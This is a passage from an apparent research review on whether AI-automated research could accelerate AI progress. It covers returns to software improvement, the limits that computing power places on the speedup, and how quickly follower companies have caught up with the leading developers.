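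The acceleration is also very mild at their middle values. They assume that doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, because researchers duplicate work and can run only a limited number of experiments. Each doubling of software then speeds up progress by only about 3.5% if *r* is 1.2, and by about 13% if *r* is 2.5.

### How far software could improve

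No algorithm can give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden assume that it falls by the same amount with every doubling. If it started at 1.2, it would drop below 1 after a sixth of the doublings possible before software reached its limit, and progress would slow from then on.

They estimate that distance by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs very roughly 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. They guess that training the first AI able to do all AI research might take 10^28, or 10,000 times as many. Since both figures are uncertain, they allow for AI learning anywhere from 100 to a million times less efficiently than a person.

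People don't learn as efficiently as possible either. The brain has far more connections than a few decades of experience can train well, and an expert spends only a small part of those decades learning things that matter for research. An AI could have much better teaching material and a learning algorithm free of the brain's physical limits. Davidson and Houlden think these improvements could add another factor of 10,000 to ten billion.

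Together, these estimates suggest that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient. The effective compute used in AI development had been growing about tenfold a year, so this would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. Even the low end is far beyond any gain researchers have measured. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 on a basic measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

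### Fitting years of progress into one

Davidson and Houlden combined these estimates with an initial speedup in software progress of 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8, and ran many simulations with different values. In about 60% of the simulations, software improvements alone produced more than three years of overall AI progress in less than one year. In about 20%, they produced more than ten years of progress in less than one year.

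These chances depend on both the size of the initial speedup and what happens afterwards. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. A company whose software progress ran steadily at six times the old pace would achieve that in a year without further acceleration. The 60% chance of three years of progress in one therefore depends mostly on the size of the initial speedup. Ten years in one would take an average software speedup of 20, the top of the range in the previous section, so it would usually require progress to keep accelerating for some time.

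Research could keep accelerating despite the time needed to train new models, because a company can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company can finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model more capable. When Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off in their simulations, the results hardly changed. When they had AI take over research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30%, though they also used more favourable values for *r* and the software limit in that version.

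### Whether AI already improves itself fast enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback from today's AI is already strong enough to sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined measure of test results from the previous section. Their condition is:

*r* × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The figure of 6.5 is the number of points a model gains on the index when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. To keep the process going, a 7-point gain has to triple research effort, so each point has to raise effort by about 15%.

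They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported the fourfold increase in output described in the previous section, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Seven points would raise research effort about 1.9 times, well short of three, so each round of improvement would lead to a smaller one.

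That result could easily change, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, which nobody knows. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of this growth but don't calculate the threshold for each. The following table shows those thresholds, calculated with their formula and with the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain per point needed | Is 9% enough? |
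|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (main training run of the largest models) | 18% | No |
| 3 times (the main estimate) | 15% | No |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 13% | No |
| 10 times (all stages, a newer estimate) | 7% | Yes |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, *r* is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI progress already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. It would not meet that condition if efficiency grew less than about sevenfold a year.

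The 9% is no more certain. It comes from people's estimates of their own output on particular projects, which is only one part of research effort. The formula in the first section turns a fourfold increase in labour into a 2.1-fold increase in progress, or about 5% per point. That isn't enough to keep research accelerating, even with tenfold growth in efficiency. The calculation also combines staff estimates about one model, Mythos Preview, with the test scores of another.

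However, an average over 16 points may understate the latest gains. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is most useful for showing what to measure, and it gives little reason to be confident that the feedback is still too weak.

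### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

The models so far combine all research effort into a single number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that, by that measure, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

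The two kinds of progress can't replace each other. If AI becomes cheaper to run but can't take over new tasks, the tasks left to people slow down the rest. If it takes over new tasks without becoming cheaper, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

The size of the human bottleneck depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do. With unlimited AI labour, the most research the company can do, compared with human staff alone, is:

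limit = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do 90% of research tasks and tasks can't replace one another at all, research can become at most 10 times faster, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the limit is about 366 times, because huge amounts of work on the automated tasks can partly make up for the shortage of work on the others.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if tasks can't replace one another | Limit with an elasticity of 0.61 | With an elasticity of 0.61 and AI labour worth 100 times the human staff |
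|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 366 | 68 |
| 99% | 100 | 134,000 | 101 |

A high limit isn't enough if the company lacks the labour to reach it, as the right-hand column shows. At 99% automation, the company could in theory do 134,000 times as much research, but its labour allows only 101 times as much. To do more, it needs more efficient AI or more chips. Progress also rises more slowly than research effort because some work is duplicated. With the λ of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use, 366 times as much research would make progress about 35 times as fast, and 68 times as much would make it about 13 times as fast.

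Progress on fixed chips can keep accelerating only if returns for capability and efficiency are each above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

The capability estimate uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to better software. From the spread of lengths among METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human hours. The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, but a much more pessimistic estimate from the same data would still give returns of about 1.4. A bigger concern is that METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while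 the research people still do often has neither.

Efficiency returns are close to 1 because each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient while the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. In simulations that varied all the inputs, capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of cases. In another 37%, only capability did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate that probability.

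Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the calculation. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth rates, and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth, 2.5 times a year, is an average of four very different estimates. The highest, 3.2 times a year, is based on the falling price of running open models and would give returns of about 1.4.

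The lowest estimate is 9% a year, which would give returns of about 0.1. It comes from an analysis that attributes most past gains to algorithms that help large training runs much more than small ones. Such gains may depend on a growing supply of chips, so they might mostly disappear if the supply were fixed. But developers had little reason to look for algorithms that suit a fixed supply while theirs was growing so fast, and AI researchers might find some.

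Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute. Counting its growth as part of research effort would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.8. Tadepalli also doesn't model fully automated research or give extra weight to AI that chooses research directions better than any person. Both could make acceleration more likely.

### When more researchers stop helping

All these models assume that more research effort always speeds up progress, even if each addition helps less than the last. Trammell (2026) doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to try changes, see the results and try again. A large group of AI researchers would also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating one another's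 work.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a company can use at once. Better tools raise the ceiling, for example by letting thousands of AI agents work together. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusion holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

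Some evidence suggests that extra AI labour currently runs into limits quite soon. When METR tested agents on speeding up the training of a small language model, they found some improvements cheaply but few more after a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept making progress at about $2,500 for each 1% gain. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that running more AI researchers does little at the moment to speed up improvements in training. But each agent in those tests worked on a single well-known problem, so the results are weaker evidence about what thousands of agents could do with a whole company's research to divide among them.

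Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since each new copy can start with everything its colleagues know. Trammell expects automation to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together usefully. Their similarity could also be a weakness, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

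### Feedback through money and other technologies

The analysis so far assumes a fixed stock of chips, but better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback can add to the feedback through research. In their main calculation, research feedback has a strength of about 0.6, and progress accelerates if the total reaches 1. Economic feedback of 0.4 would therefore be enough, though earning the money and building the chips would take time.

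*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this in more detail. In its model, discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth keeps accelerating if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if neither would alone. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this condition means that each dollar spent on running AI has to bring back more than a dollar in output.

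In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the growth rate becomes infinite within six years. That can't literally happen, but it means growth would keep speeding up until something outside the model stopped it. Tasks left to people don't prevent this if AI takes them over quickly enough. The simulation assumes AI can already do all software research, so it doesn't predict when the six years would begin.

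Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that AI progress could keep accelerating at about 50% through better software alone, about 65% through better chip technology alone, and about 80% through producing more chips alone. Producing more chips is the most likely of the three to work but also the slowest, because it needs new factories.

### What would narrow the range

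Most of the estimates for software alone are near even odds, but they are less independent than they look. Several use the same Epoch AI data on image recognition and language models, and Davidson worked on three of the studies. They also all apply the past relationship between human effort and progress to AI researchers, who would be far more numerous and might be good at different things. If that relationship doesn't hold for AI researchers, the estimates could all be wrong in the same direction.

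*r* is also close to 1, so small changes in the data can change whether progress is predicted to accelerate or fizzle out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from similar evidence that a software-driven acceleration is plausible but unproven. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after AI reached a high level of general ability. A 50% chance that progress would accelerate at all with chips held fixed seems reasonable. It is considerably less likely that progress would accelerate for long enough to fit ten years of progress into one.

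AI companies could reduce the uncertainty with data they already have. Outsiders have few reliable figures on how much computing power went into training the best models since 2024, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' improvement came from better algorithms. Outsiders know even less about how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish these figures.

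Companies could also test directly how much each new model helps by giving some teams the new model and others the previous one, then comparing their progress. To find out whether labour or chips matter more, they could ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. To measure Trammell's ceiling, someone could give groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, and see when adding agents stops helping.

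## How far computing power limits the speedup

A company with one excellent AI researcher could soon have thousands, but it would have to test all their ideas on roughly the same chips as before. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, because research might reach a point where only more computing power could speed it up.

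### Why thinking isn't enough

Some ideas are cheap to test. METR (2026) expects that developers will be able to quickly check many improvements to the later stages of training. For a change to pretraining, small trial runs can give an early indication, but developers may learn its full value only from a run that costs millions of dollars. Even cheap tests become expensive when there are many of them. In the METR tests of AI agents described in the previous section, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thought this was partly waste, because the agents always had four machines full of chips available and ran many experiments.

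Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. According to news reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and recorded another $1 billion a year for research costs that it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed the costs were spread over two years, which puts them at $2 billion. About a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI didn't release.

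Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same comparison for two Chinese companies that had just disclosed their finances to go public. Final runs took 12.3% of the research and development compute budget at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, although each company spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from a single model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. All three figures also measure spending, and a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while people wait between runs or fix failures.

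Large experiments also take time, however fast their designers think. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took OpenAI between 90 and 165 days. During a 120-day run, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do about 16 years' worth of human thinking. It could spend that time on other work, but anything that depended on the result of the run would have to wait.

### A thousand times as much labour

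How much extra labour helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute, written σ. Let L be labour and K experimental compute, both equal to 1 before automation. If they have equal weight, research output is:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes R = √(K × L). The table keeps K at 1 and increases only labour.

| Elasticity | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
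|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

A thousandfold increase in labour could therefore double research output or multiply it by 266. Greenblatt's formula from the first section is close to the row for an elasticity of 1 but gives labour slightly more weight. The earlier range of 5 to 20 times for full automation, which assumed a labour speedup of about 160, corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.75 to 1.2. If the true elasticity is 0.5, even the bottom of that range is too high.

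AI labour also needs chips. If the company moved half its chips from experiments to running the thousandfold workforce, research output would be 261 times the old level with an elasticity of 2, and 22 times with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would be no higher than before automation. In that case, the company would run far fewer AI researchers and keep most of its chips for experiments.

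The elasticity also affects whether research could keep accelerating. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research output. Once a company nears that limit, more AI researchers hardly help, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with an elasticity below 1, research could accelerate indefinitely only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. They find this implausible because in that case human researchers alone could have started an intelligence explosion.

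With an elasticity of exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but the conditions are harder to meet than the previous section suggested. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that about two thirds of research spending goes to computing power. If only the remaining third of the research input grows, the returns to research, *r*, would have to be above 3 instead of above 1. The paper's estimates of *r* for three fields of AI are all below 3.

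### What companies' past spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from how companies reacted to prices. If computing power can easily replace people, a company should buy much more of it per employee when it becomes cheap relative to wages. If it can't, the price should make little difference to the mix. Their equation is:

ln(computing power per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing power) + constant

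The study uses 27 observations, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in the years each was active from 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips.

The estimated elasticity was 2.58, meaning that when wages doubled relative to the price of computing power, companies used about six times as much computing power per employee. If that reflects how well employees and computing power can replace each other, a shortage of chips would do little to stop automated research from speeding up.

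Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. A company's experiments may have to grow with its best models, so they counted how many experiments nearly as large as those models a company could afford. Computation was getting cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, a thousand times as much labour would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

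The second result depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Under this assumption, a company could run the same number of large experiments every year. Epoch AI's figures suggest that a third may be far too low for OpenAI, depending on what counts as research. A constant error wouldn't matter, because the method uses only changes over time, but the estimate could be badly wrong if the actual ratio changed a lot.

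The first result is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 when only data since 2020 are used, and to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when compute prices are calculated differently. Companies also had a reason other than wages to buy chips, since they were discovering that larger models worked better. In 2026 Whitfill and Wu joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling their own findings "inconclusive". The data are poor, and it is still unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as models grow.

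History is evidence against a very low elasticity for computing power itself. The formula also limits the gains from adding chips, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited chips could only double what a given staff achieved. Companies probably wouldn't have kept buying so many more chips since 2012 if the extra ones had stopped helping long ago. But this argument doesn't rule out Whitfill and Wu's second version, because the size of a useful experiment may have grown as fast as the supply of chips.

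### Improvements that need large models

Whether experiments have to grow depends on whether small models benefit from the same improvements as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed improvements from a small model, one at a time and in combination, to see how much more computing power it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times as efficient. With published estimates for other improvements added, the total gain was still less than 100 times.

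Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. If that trend continues up to the size of the largest training runs of 2023, an early transformer is 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at that size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times at the same size. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and from a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data.

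These figures involve a huge extrapolation, since the models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models have many billions. Better settings might also have made the LSTM more competitive. The study doesn't test changes in data and stops at 2023, so it misses most of the recent work on reasoning and later stages of training.

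If the pattern is real, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find less to improve than past progress suggests. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only until their quality matches the available training compute. A company with 100 units of compute would gain from raising the quality of its algorithms from 10 to 100, but would gain nothing more from raising it to 1,000. However, AI researchers might find algorithms that suit a fixed supply of chips, as discussed in the previous section, and university laboratories already look for methods that suit small training runs.

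The pattern could also make good ideas harder to recognise. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm. One of Gundlach and colleagues' two main examples, the rule for dividing computing power, supports this. Researchers published a worse rule in 2020, partly because they relied on models that were too small. The other example, the transformer, does not support it. The transformer was already far better than the LSTM in tiny experiments, and its advantage visibly grew with size, so a researcher could have learned both facts without a large training run.

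### Getting more from the same chips

AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by running smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict full-size results, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu point out that human researchers already use small tests, so the bottleneck remains if the ratio of test size to full size stays fixed. AI would have to become better than people at predicting large results from small ones. If it could work with experiments a tenth as large, it could run ten times as many. A thousandfold increase in labour would then raise research output about 20-fold instead of twofold, even with an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of 0.5.

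Choosing better experiments has the same effect, and some direct evidence now shows that AI can do it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight research problems. The model or the expert decided what to try and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran every experiment on one H100 chip, for up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best of their attempts set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 43% as much computing power as the experts to reach the same score (95% confidence interval: 23% to 87%). Each of its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

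The computing power saved by the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year, an AI would get about 37 times as much out of each hour of chip time as the experts did, which would largely remove the bottleneck. But this is a lot to infer from eight problems, all easy to check and small enough for one chip. The models' final scores, regardless of the computing power used, have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. So AI is quickly getting better at matching an expert's result with less computing power, but more slowly at surpassing it. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested experiments run one after another. A company with many chips can run experiments side by side, but it then can't use the results of one to design the others.

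Planning can also reduce the number of experiments needed. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that spends part of its budget deciding what to try. On six tasks, it made 112 research attempts while a simpler system made 158, and its results were comparable or better.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train every model, so Greenblatt expects small experiments to become more informative. This doesn't help if a useful test needs nearly as many chips as the next big training run, because the company still has only enough chips for the same number of such tests.

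Together, these replies suggest that the elasticity is unlikely to be near zero for automated research as a whole. Much useful research needs only small or medium experiments, and AI already seems to choose those well. Computing power probably limits work on new pretraining methods the most, because large runs are hardest to avoid there. An effective elasticity slightly below 1 seems a reasonable guess, which would put the progress speedup in the lower half of the earlier range.

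### Testing the limit directly

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover because, they argue, more theory and more statistics on old data won't settle how far computing power limits the speedup. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much past progress came from better data.

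Other researchers have since done parts of this. The comparison of old and new datasets and model designs, described earlier, addresses the question about data, though only for small models. *TasteVal* gives every researcher the same computing power and measures who uses it best, but doesn't show how much they would achieve with more or less. As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed random budgets as something for companies to try. They suggest making the experiment cheaper by using AI agents instead of human teams. A company could give 10 or 1,000 agents the same problem with either a small or a large supply of chips. If the extra agents helped only when they had extra chips, the elasticity would be low.

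Such an experiment would still provide little evidence about the largest models, because testing an idea on them takes a full-sized training run. Only a few companies can afford one, and they have little reason to publish the results.

### What a shortage of chips would mean for rivals

A low elasticity would slow everyone down and change which advantages matter. The table shows the leader's research output as a multiple of the follower's in three situations, assuming the two companies start with equally good staff.

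| Elasticity | Equal chips, but only the leader has 1,000 times the labour | Human staff at both, but the leader has five times the chips | AI does the research at both, and the leader has five times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 32 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 266 | 2.6 | 5 |

If chips are the bottleneck, automating research first gives a developer little advantage over a rival with as many chips. Having more chips becomes more valuable after automation, however easily research labor can substitute for computing power, because a developer with five times as many chips can run five times as many AI researchers as well as five times as many experiments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) similarly predicts that research results will depend increasingly on how much computation a researcher can pay for.

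With the λ of 0.6 used in the previous section to allow for duplicated work, five times as much research would let the leader progress about 2.6 times as fast as the follower. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would then fall about 1.6 years further behind every year.

But followers do learn from leaders. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip many of the experiments that showed the leader what works, and use more of its computing power for final runs. MiniMax's spending fits this pattern, but Z.ai's looks much like OpenAI's. Copying may also be worth less to a company with few chips. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the same algorithm gives a larger gain in a larger training run, so a follower could know everything the leader knows and still gain less from it.

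So far, having the most chips hasn't been enough to pull away. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, yet its models are among the strongest in 2026. But people still directed most of the research at both companies in 2025, and the table suggests that a difference in chips matters least when they do.

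## How quickly followers have caught up so far

While people still directed most AI research, the leading American companies stayed so close that the lead changed repeatedly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined measure of test results that METR also used, OpenAI had the top-scoring public model in August 2025, Google in November, OpenAI in December, Google in February 2026 and OpenAI again in March. Some of these leads were smaller than the margin of error. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score on a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

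### How long the lags are

One way to measure a follower's lag is to count the time between the first day a rival had a public model at least as good and the day the follower released its own. Based on scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Anthropic was about three and a half months behind in August and November 2025, level with OpenAI in February 2026 and two months behind in April. Meta was also two months behind in April.

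Chinese developers were further behind. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025 their models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now mostly Chinese, so the lag between open and closed models is now largely the lag between China and the United States.

Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months from the start of 2023 to October 2025, and by four months in the first five months of 2026. The newer estimate is generous because it counts an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of repeated score calculations on resampled test results. If the open model's central score must be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months.

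The lag is probably closer to six months. The open models were 8 points behind on the index, and Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Other testers use different questions. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did much the same for the next leading Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured only hacking ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and counted back from each open model to the first closed model with the same score. The most recent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings.

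| Follower's model | Date | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Epoch AI, general | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, general | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, general | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, general | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

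The lags have changed little while AI has taken over more of the leaders' research. Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose by a month. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. These changes are about as large as the disagreements between testers, so neither is good evidence of a trend.

But a lag of the same length now represents more progress. METR estimated that, across all developers, models had improved about 1.4 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, a six-month lag equals about eight and a half months of progress at the old pace.

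### Why the tests disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro was either two or eight months behind American models, depending on the tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, it did about as well as American models that were two months old. CAISI included questions that aren't public and found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On one private test, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

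Developers often tune their models to well-known tests, and the models then do worse on unfamiliar questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests and finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. American companies also overstate their models' performance. SPAR Research (2026) found that companies report scores about five percentage points higher than independent testers do, with no significant difference between the two countries.

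CAISI is part of the US government, which wants America to be ahead, so its findings warrant some caution. However, it committed to a list of tests before it saw the results.

Percentages can make a gap look much smaller than it is. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence that the difference in scores had fallen to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. CAISI's method shows why such figures are hard to interpret. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

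p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Under this formula, an advantage in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every task. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds are roughly 13 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek's model solves 96% of an easy set of tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.7%. If it solves 20% of a harder set, GPT-5.5 should solve about 76%. Averaging mostly easy tests would therefore make the two models look nearly equal.

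The measured lag also depends on how it is counted. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, five months after the first American model with a higher score on Epoch AI's index. But GPT-5 had been out for more than eight months by the time any Chinese model beat it. The two lags differ because the best score on the index stayed close to GPT-5's level for three months and then jumped.

A follower can also be close on average and still lack an important ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published in July, and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the hacking tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models ran code of their choice on the target in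 an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

Some of the testing probably exaggerates the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. CAISI ran several American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so it compared GLM-5.2 with versions that ordinary customers couldn't use.

### How followers learn from the leader

Followers can copy a method the leader has published, or work it out from public hints. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Epoch AI describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information.

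Catching up this way would work badly if the leader's methods changed every week. The leader would make about 17 changes in four months, and another 13 if the follower then needed three months to train a model. The follower could skip to the newest method it knew about, but the leader would have little reason to publish its latest one. Improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch should spread faster. In Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, MIT researcher Shayne Longpre says that much progress now comes from such improvements, and that companies release new variants every week or two.

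Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. Epoch AI points out that they move in both directions, and that the richest companies can outbid the others. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Hiring someone usually takes weeks or months, so if methods changed every week, the details a new employee remembered would be out of date by their first day. A general sense of which approaches work would stay useful for longer. But if AI did most of the research, the staff might never have known the details.

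Distillation is much quicker. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. A follower running 1,000 conversations at once, each producing 100 tokens a second, could collect 4 billion tokens in half a day and 100 billion in 12 days. The follower doesn't need to know how the leader built the model, so weekly changes in the leader's methods wouldn't stop it as long as the leader kept selling its newest models.

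Distillation has limits. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while the largest of the smaller models distilled from it scored 72.6% and the smallest scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere. A follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do its own large-scale training by trial and error.

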